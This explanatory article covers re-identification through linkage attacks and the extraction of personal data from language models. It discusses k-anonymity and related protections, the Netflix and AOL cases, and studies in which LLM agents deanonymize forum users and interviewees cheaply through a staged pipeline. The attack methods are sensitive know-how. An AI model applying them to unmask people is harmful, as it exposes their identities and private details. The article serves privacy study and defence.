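# Re-identification attacks and the extraction of personal data from language models

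## The two attacks and the question of whether one explains the other

Re-identification means working out which person a record belongs to after its publisher has removed the names. Researchers have done this to several supposedly anonymous datasets, and *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) lists Netflix's film ratings and AOL's search logs among the classic cases. Extraction, a newer attack, recovers a machine-learning model's training data, including any personal details it may contain, by querying the model or inspecting its internals. Both attacks can reveal a fact about a particular person that nobody meant to disclose, which raises the question of whether they are fundamentally the same attack.

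The simplest re-identification attack matches records from two sources. Suppose a hospital publishes a table of its patients for research. It deletes the names but keeps each patient's postcode, date of birth, sex and diagnosis. An electoral roll lists names with postcodes, dates of birth and sex. Someone who has both can look for a patient and a voter who share all three values. If only one patient and only one voter match, and the roll covers everyone in the area, they are the same person, and the attacker learns that person's diagnosis.

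An extraction attack recovers personal data from a language model without needing a table. Suppose a company trains a model on text that includes a forum post in which a woman gives her phone number. Later, a stranger types the opening words of the post, and the model produces the rest, including her number.

*El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a man who received at least eight calls or messages in three months from customers of cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies, after Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT had given out his number by mistake. A chatbot may reproduce such a number from its training text, retrieve it from a web page while answering, or generate digits that happen to belong to somebody. Only the first is extraction, and it is impossible to tell from the calls alone which one occurred.

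### What the attacker brings to the data

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Engineers more often use the term PII (personally identifiable information) for a narrower class of details, such as emails, phone numbers and addresses. A direct identifier is a value that identifies one person by itself, such as a full name or an email address. The hospital deleted the direct identifiers and assumed that was enough.

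The table still contained a quasi-identifier, a set of attributes that together can single a person out. Postcode, birth date and sex are the standard example. In social-media text, the set is less fixed. In *PANORAMA*, Selvam and Ghosh (2025) built a collection of 384,789 artificial texts about 9,674 invented people and counted job title, employer, education, location and a spouse's name among the quasi-identifiers. They scattered these details through forum posts, reviews and comments. The invented people use different account names on different sites, but most of the texts contain enough context for a reader to group them by person.

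The electoral roll is the attacker's auxiliary information, meaning what the attacker already knows about a person from outside the release. Informal knowledge, such as a colleague's memory of a birthday, also counts. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, uses the term "additional information" in its draft guidelines of July 2026. Recipients differ in how much of it they can obtain, so the same data may be anonymous for one recipient and personal for another, as *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) explains.

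A linkage attack matches released records with auxiliary information using attributes that appear in both. It depends on singling out, which means isolating one person's record with a description that fits nobody else in the dataset.

### How a language model is trained and queried

A language model is a mathematical function. Its input is a stretch of text and its output is a list of probabilities, one for each token that could come next. A token is a short unit of text: a character, a word or a piece of a word, in the definition of Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*

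The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. At the start the weights are arbitrary and the predictions worthless. The training program takes a passage from the corpus (the collected training text), checks at each position how much probability the model gave to the token that actually follows, and shifts the weights so that this probability would have been a little higher. It repeats the step across the whole corpus. The model's probability for a text of n tokens is a product,

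P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

and training lowers the negative logarithm of this quantity, summed over the training text.

Learning grammar and general facts helps a model predict almost every next token, so it accounts for most of the fall in training loss. But the loss also falls very slightly when the model gives a higher probability to the last digit of one particular phone number. Retaining information that depends on particular training examples, rather than on general patterns, is called memorisation. Brown and colleagues note that models are especially likely to memorise atypical examples, which are also more likely to be private.

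How much a model can retain depends partly on its size. Brännvall and colleagues start with linear regression, where the weights are a few coefficients computed from summary statistics. A large model has billions of weights, so it can hold details of individual records. The researchers place a trained model anywhere between an aggregate statistic and a copy of the original records, depending on how much detail it retains. Even when a model is close to a copy, its weights file has no row for each person that somebody could look up and delete.

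Software running a language model splits the user's prompt into tokens, computes the probabilities for the next token, chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same continuation. Other settings draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) used greedy decoding to look for stored details. They prompted models with up to 80 tokens that had preceded an email address, an IP address or a phone number in the training text. The largest model they tested completed 13.6% of 483 such details exactly, and it completed phone numbers far less often than email addresses.

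### How forum posts reach a training corpus

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) traces how personal data reaches models through a dataset of captioned images. Someone posts personal information, possibly about someone else, on a website. An archiver such as the nonprofit Common Crawl copies the site along with much of the rest of the web. Curators filter the archive into a dataset, which developers download to train models. Text can take the same route, or a shorter one if the developer owns the platform.

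Developers now summarize their training data using the European Commission's template, the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists posts from the social network X, except those of users who have opted out. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Muse Spark, lists publicly shared posts from Instagram and Facebook. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl and, among the sites its own crawler visits, "community and general-interest sites". Each of the three companies reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. On a separate page about its training data, Meta acknowledges that the datasets may include names or other details that people share publicly.

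Forum posts are valuable enough that companies go to court over them. Masnick and Cushing report on the blog Techdirt that Reddit has a deal giving Google access to its data, and that it has sued the search-scraping company SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity over posts collected through Google's results. Reddit is also suing the AI developer Anthropic. According to *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026), the judge in that case found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement.

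None of the companies' summaries gives a count of the phone numbers in the text, but Subramani and colleagues were able to search the Pile, a public corpus of 383 billion tokens. They estimate that it contains about 12.6 million email addresses, 4.4 million IP addresses and 278,000 North American phone numbers, plus some 29,000 numbers written with the country code. The phone number figures are rough, because the search flagged nearly 1.3 million strings as numbers without a country code and hand checks suggested that only about a fifth were genuine. One false match was 2147483647, the largest value of a common integer type in programming, which starts with a Dallas area code. The newest models are trained on corpora more than 25 times the size of the Pile, but their developers also filter them, so the Pile's counts can't simply be scaled up.

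Filtering helps unevenly. SpacexAI and OpenAI both state that they filter their data to reduce personal information, but neither publishes how much gets through. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on another large language model, gives more detail. The model's developers replace email addresses and numeric identifiers in their own corpora with placeholders, but they use public datasets as distributed, on the ground that the publishers have already dealt with PII. Hong and colleagues, however, found credit card and passport numbers in a public dataset whose curators had taken steps to sanitise it. That dataset consisted of captioned images, so the result does not measure how well filters for running text perform. A filter for email addresses and numeric identifiers would also miss a sentence in which a nurse mentions an age, a district and a diagnosis, because it contains neither.

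Brown and colleagues point out that people do not always intend a public post for anyone beyond their acquaintances, and that one person's private information often appears in text that other people wrote. Deleting a post used to be a fair remedy because cached copies eventually disappeared from search results. But deleting it does not change a model already trained on it, as Selvam and Ghosh observe, and retraining is expensive.

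### The explanatory claim and the transfer claim

One claim is that linkage explains extraction because both attacks work the same way. The prompt corresponds to the electoral roll, the weights to the hospital table, and the completed phone number to the diagnosis. If this is right, whatever makes linkage succeed should also make extraction succeed. The attacker should need facts about the person that also appear in the training text, and rarer combinations of facts should work better.

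This view has some merit, because a prompt does draw on what the attacker already has. But the words before a phone number in a post may be generic, such as an invitation to call after six, and identify nobody in particular. The weights also contain no list of records for the attacker to compare with the prompt. The literature tends to treat the attacks separately. *SoK* (2025), a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, treats memorisation and re-identification by linkage as separate privacy risks. Brännvall and colleagues describe released records as open to isolation, linkage and inference, but regard inference as the main risk for trained models.

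The transfer claim is that protections designed against linkage also protect model weights. The most relevant protection here is k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every record shares its quasi-identifier values with at least k−1 others. With k = 5, any full set of quasi-identifier values matches either no record or at least five. *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the discovery that combinations such as postcode, sex and date of birth are often unique.

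Researchers have already extended the idea from tables to running text. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) describes an intruder who takes phrases from a document with the names removed and searches for them in the original collection. The attack counts as successful if fewer than k originals match, with k set to 2 or 5. The defence is to reword the phrases that make a document identifiable. One might hope that a model trained on such text, or the weights themselves, could have the same property. Weights also resemble a published table in that, as Brännvall and colleagues stress, whoever receives them can copy and examine them without limit, and the publisher cannot take them back. A provider that only answers queries can close the service. But before anyone could call a set of weights k-anonymous, they would have to specify what in it counts as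 a record and what counts as a quasi-identifier.

The two claims are independent. Removing a phone number from a post before anyone publishes or trains on it defeats both attacks, even if they have nothing else in common. Conversely, extraction could closely follow the logic of linkage while k-anonymity remained useless for weights, because k-anonymity is defined on rows and weights have none.

### Mara's forum

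In an invented example, a local forum has six members. Only one of them, Mara, is a nurse born in 1987 who lives in postcode district 402. She has written on the forum about her migraine treatment and has given her phone number in three posts.

Suppose the forum's operator publishes a table with one row per member, without names, giving occupation, birth year, district and any medical treatment the member has discussed. An attacker who picks a row at random has a one in six chance of finding Mara's. If the attacker knows that Mara is a nurse, born in 1987, from district 402, they can find her row every time and learn about the migraine treatment. This attack is called linkage, and the three facts the attacker already knew are the auxiliary information.

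Suppose instead that a company trains a language model on the posts. The attacker knows all but the last four digits of Mara's phone number, and prompts the model with the words that precede the number in one of the posts, followed by the known digits. There are 10,000 possible endings, so a blind guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. This is the baseline, the attacker's chance of being right with one guess and no access to the release or the model. If the attacker can check 100 different endings, the baseline rises to 1 in 100.

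Suppose each digit is one token. If the model has retained nothing about Mara's number, each correct digit has a probability of about 1/10, and the product formula gives the four-digit ending a probability of about 1/10,000, the same as the blind guess. But the number appeared in three posts, and Selvam and Ghosh found that models reproduce text more often when it is repeated in the training data. If those posts had raised the probability of each correct digit to 0.9, the ending would have a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and greedy decoding would produce it on the first attempt.

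## How people are re-identified in released datasets

Database programmers call the matching step in a linkage attack a join. It pairs rows in the released dataset with rows in a list of names when the values in their shared columns match.

The table from Mara's forum might look like this:

| Row | Occupation | Birth year | District | Treatment discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teacher | 1987 | 402 | Allergy injections |
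| 2 | Nurse | 1987 | 405 | None |
| 3 | Driver | 1991 | 405 | Insulin |
| 4 | Nurse | 1987 | 402 | Migraine treatment |
| 5 | Nurse | 1991 | 402 | Physiotherapy |
| 6 | Teacher | 1979 | 405 | None |

Suppose a local choir posts a list of its members with their occupations, birth years and districts, and Mara is on it. Her occupation, birth year and district each match three rows of the forum's table. Any two together match two rows, and all three match only row 4, so the attacker learns about her migraine treatment.

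The join can still match the wrong person. Another nurse born in 1987 may live in district 402 but never have joined the forum. If she sings in the choir and Mara doesn't, the join attaches Mara's treatment to the other nurse's name. To rule this out, the attacker has to know either that the person on the list belongs to the forum or that nobody else in the district fits the description. Census data can help show that nobody else fits.

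### How many people three facts single out

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, describes buying the voter registration list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. The list included each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. Many states were then distributing hospital records that contained ZIP code, birth date and sex along with diagnoses. According to the Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?*, Sweeney used a voter list to find the medical information of a former governor of Massachusetts.

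Sweeney used 1990 census data to estimate how many Americans were exposed in this way. She found that 87% of the population, or 216 million of 248 million people, were likely to be unique by ZIP code, birth date and sex. The figure was 53% with the town in place of the ZIP code, and 18% with the county.

Sweeney's 87% figure is probably too high. Golle (2006) repeated the calculation in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle didn't have enough detail about Sweeney's method to explain the difference, but suspected it came from the 1990 data, which gave ages by ZIP code only in coarse bands.

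Sweeney's counting rule may be another cause. For each ZIP code and age band, Sweeney compared the number of residents with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. For ages 19 to 24, there are 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If a ZIP code had no more than 4,380 residents of that age, Sweeney treated all of them as likely to be unique. But birth dates are not spread that evenly. If 4,380 people are distributed at random among 4,380 combinations, the chance that a given person shares their combination with nobody else is only (1 − 1/4,380)^4,379, or about 37%.

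Golle accounted for people who share a ZIP code, sex and full date of birth. If n people in a ZIP code have the same sex and birth year, and births are spread evenly over the year, the chance that a given person shares a birthday with none of the others is (364/365)^(n−1). For Americans under 50, the median group had about 200 people, which gives 58%, close to the national figure.

Most of the risk comes from the exact date of birth. Golle found that 4.2% of people were unique within their ZIP code when only the month and year of birth were given, and 0.2% when only the year was given. A publisher who releases three demographic columns can therefore remove most of the uniqueness by rounding the date of birth. *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*, the Future of Privacy Forum's reply to a later study by Sweeney, argued that such cases should not count against de-identification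 in general, and Golle's figures lend this some support.

Counting only unique people understates exposure. In Golle's county figures, a full birth date and sex single out 14.8% of people and place 43.6% in groups of five or fewer, where one more fact may be enough to identify someone. Reporting smaller areas also undoes the protection gained by rounding the birth date. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) cites a finding from the 2010 census that 44% of the population was unique by census block, age and sex.

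### Phone locations and search logs

Rounding helps much less when a record is a long trace of someone's activity. De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied fifteen months of mobile-phone location data for 1.5 million people. Each data point placed a person near a particular antenna at a particular hour. Four such points were enough to single out 95% of the people.

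The researchers then made the places and times coarser and found that uniqueness fell roughly as the 1/10 power of the resolution. By that formula, a publisher would have to coarsen the data about a thousandfold to halve the share of unique people. Using city-sized areas and time windows of several days would hide more people, but the data would then be too coarse for most studies of how people travel.

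The share of people whom four points single out can be lower than 95%. In phone data from Shenzhen, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people, and that further points raised this only to about 80%. Singling people out also does not name them, since an attacker would still need four points about a known person from another source. But a bigger dataset does not give much protection. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* gives a lower bound of 22% on the risk, while the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts no more than 5%.

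Search logs are even harder to coarsen because people type identifying details into their searches. In 2006 AOL released a large set of searches with each user's name replaced by a number. Schneier (2006), in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*, quotes the New York Times on how its reporters traced one of the numbers. The user had searched for a gardening service in a small town, homes sold in one housing development there, and several people with the same surname. Those searches led the reporters to a woman who recognised them as hers when the reporters read some to her.

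Twenty years later, this no longer requires a reporter. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* tested AOL search histories on an agent, a language model that can run web searches and decide what to look up next. The researchers first removed histories in which people had searched for their own names or pasted in their résumés, then picked 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs or unusual interests. In 10 cases, the agent proposed an identity that the researchers could corroborate from public sources. Because they chose promising histories, 10 out of 40 is not an estimate of the share of AOL users at risk. They also had no answer key, so the corroborated matches are well supported but not certain.

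### The Netflix algorithm

In October 2006 Netflix published 100,480,507 film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed the names and kept the films, the ratings from one to five stars, and the dates. Netflix told contestants that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find them in the data, because it was only a sample and Netflix had altered some of it.

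A simple join would indeed struggle here. It needs exact agreement, and a colleague who remembers that somebody loved a film last spring may be a star or a month out. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, replaced exact agreement with a score. The attacker starts with a short list of films that the target has rated, with approximate ratings and dates. The algorithm compares this list, aux, with every record r′ in the release:

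Score(aux, r′) = Σᵢ wt(i) · ( e^(−|ρᵢ − ρ′ᵢ| / ρ₀) + e^(−|dᵢ − d′ᵢ| / d₀) )

The sum runs over the films on the attacker's list. For film i, ρᵢ and dᵢ are the rating and date that the attacker believes to be right, while ρ′ᵢ and d′ᵢ are those in the candidate record. The constants ρ₀ = 1.5 stars and d₀ = 30 days control how fast the credit fades with distance. An exact rating earns 1, a rating one star off earns 0.51, and a date two weeks off earns 0.63. A film that the candidate never rated earns nothing. (The paper prints the exponents without the minus signs and absolute values, but the formula needs them to reward close matches.)

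The weight wt(i) makes films with few ratings count for more, because a match on a blockbuster that thousands of people have seen eliminates few candidates. The weight equals 1/log|supp(i)|, where |supp(i)| is the number of subscribers who rated film i, so a match on a film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as a match on one with 100,000.

Some record always gets the highest score, even if the target is not in the release at all. That was a real possibility, since only about an eighth of Netflix's subscribers were in it. So the algorithm also measures how far the winner stands out:

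eccentricity = (highest score − second-highest score) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of all the scores. If the eccentricity is below 1.5, the algorithm reports no match. Suppose the best score is 1.2 and σ is 0.1. A runner-up at 0.5 gives an eccentricity of 7, and the attacker accepts the match. A runner-up at 1.1 gives an eccentricity of 1, and the attacker learns only that there are at least two plausible candidates. To test this rule, Narayanan and Shmatikov ran the algorithm on a subscriber's details, deleted that subscriber's record and ran it again. With enough known ratings, the algorithm usually found the record the first time and reported no match the second.

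The attack singled out 99% of records from eight ratings, even when two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings with dates correct to within three days were enough for 68%. For the other 32%, the attacker needed only about 3 more bits of information to identify the record, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely candidates, compared with 19 bits at the outset. Without dates, getting six of eight films right was enough to single out 84% of subscribers, provided the films were outside the 500 most popular.

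So little information goes so far because the data are sparse: each subscriber has rated a tiny fraction of the films, and most have no close double anywhere in the release. Narayanan and Shmatikov prove a bound for a simpler version of the algorithm, which accepts a record only if it fits every fact the attacker has. Suppose a wrong record agrees with a randomly chosen fact about the target with probability less than 1 − δ. It then fits m such facts with probability less than (1 − δ)^m. Among N records, the chance that any wrong one fits them all is at most N(1 − δ)^m, so m facts keep the chance of a false match below ε if

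m ≥ log(N/ε) / log(1/(1 − δ)).

If a wrong record has less than a one-in-ten chance of matching each fact, eight facts keep the chance of a false match below 1% among 480,189 records. A release a hundred times larger would require only ten facts, so making a dataset larger does little to protect people with distinctive records.

These percentages come from simulations in which the researchers took the attacker's knowledge from the record itself and added errors. They also tried a real outside source, the public ratings of a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). Two of these users matched Netflix records, with eccentricities of about 28 and 15, while almost all the others scored 2 or less. Narayanan and Shmatikov could not confirm the two matches, and they present them as a proof of concept, not an estimate of the share of IMDb users an attacker could find. But one of the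 matched Netflix records contained ratings that the person had not posted on IMDb, and the researchers could guess at the person's politics and religion from them.

The attack also undermines the idea of a fixed quasi-identifier. In Mara's table, the publisher can list the columns that outsiders might know. But a Netflix record has thousands of columns, one for each film, and a different handful may identify each subscriber, depending on what a colleague remembers.

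Language-model agents can now run this attack from plain instructions. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* tested it on pools of 1,000 Netflix users, where a blind guess would be right 0.1% of the time. The attacker received noisy ratings from one user in the pool. With eight ratings, the original algorithm and an agent based on GPT-5 both succeeded about 99% of the time. With two, the agent identified the right user 79.2% of the time, against 56.0% to 60.2% for the algorithm, depending on how much error in the dates it tolerated. An agent based on Claude 4.5 succeeded only 53.3% of the time with two ratings, often because it did not narrow several candidates down to one.

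### From ratings to free text

The Netflix method needs a table of films and dates, so investigators could not use it on most pseudonymous forum accounts without reading the posts and filling in a table by hand. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to do this work in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*.

Researchers tested re-identification on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, which allowed the answers to be checked. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, account handles, personal websites and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify each user. It identified 226 correctly, or 67% of the total (its recall), and gave 25 wrong names, so 90% of its answers were right (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

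On Reddit the same approach gave weaker results. It identified 13 of 25 people who posted in academic communities, with 72% precision, and 9 of 36 who had asked for career advice, with 90% precision. Lermen and colleagues think the career posters were harder to find because many discussed software engineering in general terms, without mentioning an employer or project.

An agent that searches the open web is hard to study because outsiders can't tell how much the search engine contributed to the result. The researchers therefore also built a four-stage pipeline and tested it on a closed set of 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Given a named person, the pipeline had to find that person's Hacker News account.

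In the extract stage, a language model turns each account's posts into a short biography. In the search stage, another model converts each biography into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meaning, and the program keeps the 100 accounts whose embeddings are closest to that of the LinkedIn profile. In the reason stage, a cheap model picks the most likely of the 100, or none, and a stronger model checks the choice. In the calibrate stage, the program gives no answer if the stronger model's stated confidence is below a threshold. This threshold serves the same purpose as the eccentricity test in the Netflix attack.

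For comparison, Lermen and colleagues adapted the Netflix attack to the same data. They reduced each person to a checklist of 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages, and scored the overlap between checklists, giving rare attributes more weight. They set each method's threshold so that 99% of its answers were right. At this 99% precision, the adapted Netflix attack found 0.1% of the targets, while the pipeline found 4.4% with the search stage alone and 45.1% with the reason stage added. At 90% precision, the three figures were 0.1%, 26.3% and 54.2%.

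In two further tests, the researchers split each Reddit user's history into two accounts for the pipeline to match. The first test covered 9,781 people who discussed films both in Reddit's main film community and in at least one of five smaller ones. Using only their opinions of films, the pipeline matched 2.8% of them at 99% precision. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of people whose two accounts had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more, which is consistent with the Netflix results. The second test split each person's comments into an earlier and a later part, a year apart, and used comments on all topics. The full pipeline matched about a third of 5,000 people at 99% precision, from a pool of 10,000 candidates.

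In all these headline results, every target had a match in the pool. A real attacker often looks for people who aren't there, and the paper gives a formula for what happens then. Let π be the share of targets who do have a match. Let TPR be the share of these that the attack gets right, and FMR the share that it gets wrong. FPIR is the share of the remaining targets, those without a match, for whom it gives an answer anyway. Then

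precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR).

A hypothetical attack might correctly identify half of the targets who are present in the data and give a wrong answer for 1% of all targets, present or absent. If every target is present, its precision is 98%. If only one in a hundred is present, two-thirds of its answers are wrong. The researchers' pipeline can reduce such errors by answering less often. They calculate that it would keep a recall of about 9% at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a match.

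#### The interview transcripts

All of those tests used people who were easy to check because they had not hidden their identities. The exception in the paper is a set of 1,250 interviews about people's use of AI at work, which the AI company Anthropic published in December 2025 after redacting some details. An AI interviewer conducted the interviews, including 125 with scientists, whom it asked to describe a recent research project.

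Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, treated those projects as quasi-identifiers. A language model found 24 transcripts that mentioned published work. Another model, with web search, then looked for the publications and rated its confidence in each candidate. Li checked the seven cases with the highest rating against the publications by hand and accepted six. Some of the publications were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the candidates. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

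Li reported the findings to Anthropic, which replied that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic clarified the dataset's description but had not withdrawn the dataset by January 8, 2026.

Lermen and colleagues later ran an agent on 33 of the scientists' transcripts. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be right. That rate is similar to Li's, on a different selection of transcripts. Both teams had to judge the matches themselves because neither had a list of the scientists' real names.

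#### How far the results carry over

Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high, for three reasons. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile are probably less careful than people who want to stay anonymous. The researchers' clean-up also left in employers, colleagues' names and local businesses. In the Reddit tests, two halves of one account are likely to resemble each other more than a person's public and secret accounts would.

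They argue that the rate of wrong answers should be the same for average profiles, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to make more mistakes on them. Even if that is true, precision could fall. At 99% precision and 45.1% recall, the pipeline answers wrongly for about 0.5% of targets. If more cautious users cut its recall to 5% and the wrong answers stayed at 0.5%, its precision would be about 91%, or one false identification in eleven. That would still be accurate enough to frighten somebody who relies on a pseudonym.

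The models may also have recognised some of these people from their training data. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most training corpora include Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn, though they cannot check because developers rarely disclose what they trained on. They point out that the pipeline did better when the model put more effort into reasoning, which memorisation alone would not explain. This is fairly weak evidence, since extra reasoning could also help a model use something it remembers. A test on accounts created after the model's training ended would be more convincing. The researchers add that the threat to users is the same either way, which is a fair warning but does not show how much of the auxiliary information came from the model's weights.

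### What a linkage attack needs

The attack works only if the release keeps each person's data together and separate from everyone else's. AOL's release did this by giving each user a number, which let reporters link searches that mentioned a town, a housing development and a surname. If AOL had published the same searches in random order without the numbers, the reporters could not have known that one person typed all three. Similarly, the operator of Mara's forum could publish only a count of members who have discussed each treatment, so that an attacker would have no individual row to match.

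Within a person's record there must be a combination that few others share. This is the condition that k-anonymity targets.

The attacker also needs auxiliary information that overlaps with the record, because someone who knows nothing in a record cannot link it to a person, even if the record is unique. Lermen and colleagues therefore left out Reddit users with no film in common between the two halves of their data. The overlap can be small and partly wrong, as the Netflix results show.

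Finally, the attacker must tell right matches from wrong ones. The AOL reporters could ask the woman, and Li could compare a transcript with a thesis, but an attacker working through thousands of accounts has to rely on a score. The adapted Netflix attack ranked the right Hacker News account first for 5.1% of the LinkedIn profiles, far above the baseline of about 1 in 89,000. Even so, an attacker who always accepted the top-ranked account would have been wrong about 95% of the time.

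## What k-anonymity guarantees and where it fails for tables

A linkage attack is less reliable when several people fit the same record. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) reports that six people on the Cambridge voter list had the Massachusetts governor's birth date. Three were men, and only one of those lived in his ZIP code. If the medical records had left out the ZIP code, three men on the voter list would have matched his record instead of one.

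A publisher cannot count the people who match a released record in every list an attacker might hold, so Sweeney proposed counting the matching rows in the release itself. If at least k rows share quasi-identifier values, and each row belongs to a different person, then at least k people have those values.

### Generalising the forum table

For a table T with quasi-identifier Q, let t[Q] be the values that row t has in the columns of Q. The equivalence class of t is the set of rows with the same values:

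E(t) = {s ∈ T : s[Q] = t[Q]}

The table is k-anonymous with respect to Q if |E(t)| ≥ k for every row t.

In the table from Mara's forum, Q consists of occupation, birth year and district. Every row is alone in its class, so the table is only 1-anonymous. The operator can enlarge the classes by generalisation, which replaces a value with a less specific one, or by suppression, which blanks a value or deletes a whole row. Suppose the operator may widen a birth year to a ten-year band and then to a twenty-year band. One 3-anonymous version is:

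| Occupation | Birth year | District | Treatment discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1985–1994 | 402 | Allergy injections |
| Any | 1985–1994 | 402 | Migraine treatment |
| Any | 1985–1994 | 402 | Physiotherapy |
| Any | 1975–1994 | 405 | Insulin |
| Any | 1975–1994 | 405 | None |
| Any | 1975–1994 | 405 | None |

Someone with the choir's membership list can still tell that Mara is in the first class, but not which of its three rows is hers. In general, an attacker who knows only a person's quasi-identifier values cannot pick out that person's record with confidence above 1/k (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007, *t-Closeness*). The rows also remain true, though less precise, whereas adding random noise can make an individual record false (Sweeney, *Achieving k-anonymity privacy protection using generalization and suppression*).

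The 1/k limit holds only if the publisher knows which columns outsiders could learn from other sources. Sweeney states this assumption explicitly and accepts that a publisher who gets it wrong will release data that is less anonymous than intended. Each person must also have only one row, since otherwise all three rows in a class of three could belong to the same person.

The attacker must also have no other reason to prefer one row to another. The order of the rows can provide one, because if the operator publishes two versions of the table in the same order, anyone can line them up and combine the details. Shuffling the rows prevents this. Sweeney claims protection only against direct matching with known outside sources, and warns that other inferences may still identify people.

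### When a class shares one sensitive value

Suppose all three members in district 402 had written about migraine treatment. An attacker would still have only a one in three chance of choosing Mara's row, but would learn her treatment with certainty because all three rows give the same one. k-anonymity does not prevent this attack, called the homogeneity attack, because its definition places no condition on the treatment column.

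In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues estimate how often everyone in a class would share the same sensitive value by chance. Their example is a table of 60,000 people in classes of five, where the sensitive column has three equally likely values unrelated to the other columns. This happens in a given class with probability 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81, so about 148 of the 12,000 classes would expose their members, some 740 people in all. The figure is only a rough guide because real classes vary in size and diagnoses vary with age.

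An attacker can also rule values out. In the forum's actual 3-anonymous table, a colleague who knows that Mara has no allergies and has never needed physiotherapy can infer that she had migraine treatment.

Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed ℓ-diversity to address both problems. A table is ℓ-diverse if every equivalence class contains at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. An attacker then needs ℓ − 1 damaging facts about a person to rule out all but one value. *A-COMPASS* (2026), a formal treatment of anonymity in tables, gives an example of a table that is 2-anonymous but only 1-diverse, because one of its four classes has a single sensitive value.

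The simplest reading of "well-represented" is that the class has ℓ distinct values. A stricter version uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the values are spread. If p(s) is the share of the class with value s, every class must satisfy

−Σₛ p(s) log p(s) ≥ log ℓ.

Mara's class has three treatments, each with a share of 1/3, so it reaches ℓ = 3. The other class has "None" twice and "Insulin" once. It contains two distinct values, but its entropy corresponds to an ℓ of only about 1.9 because one value is more common.

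Diversity alone can still permit a large disclosure. Li and colleagues imagine 10,000 people tested for a virus, of whom 1% are positive. A class that is half positive and half negative is as diverse as possible with two values, yet each member's apparent chance of being positive rises from 1% to 50%. A class with 49 positives and one negative has the same entropy as a class with one positive and 49 negatives, but a member of the first appears 98% likely to be positive and a member of the second only 2%. Distinct values can also be similar enough to reveal sensitive information. If the three diagnoses in a class are gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer, an attacker who knows that someone is in the class learns that they have a stomach disease.

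Li and colleagues therefore compare each class with the whole table. A table has t-closeness if, in every equivalence class, the distribution of the sensitive attribute is within a distance t of its distribution in the whole table. They measure this with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability between values:

D(P, Q) = min Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ

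Here P is the distribution in the class, Q is the distribution in the table, fᵢⱼ is the amount moved from value i to value j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two values. In the virus example, with a distance of 1 between positive and negative, the half-positive class is 0.49 from the table, the class with 49 positives is 0.97 away, and the class with one positive is 0.01 away. Only the last class would meet a threshold of t = 0.1.

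The distance also depends on how far apart the values are. Suppose a table has nine salaries, from 3,000 to 11,000 in steps of 1,000, and the distance between the lowest and highest is set to 1. A class with the three lowest salaries is 0.375 from the whole table, while a class with 6,000, 8,000 and 11,000 is 0.167 from it.

This protection makes the table less useful for research. A medical researcher may want to know whether a disease is more common in one district or age group, but t-closeness limits how much the classes can differ. Li and colleagues accept this loss because a clear link between the quasi-identifier and the disease also lets an attacker infer an individual's diagnosis.

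### When two releases overlap

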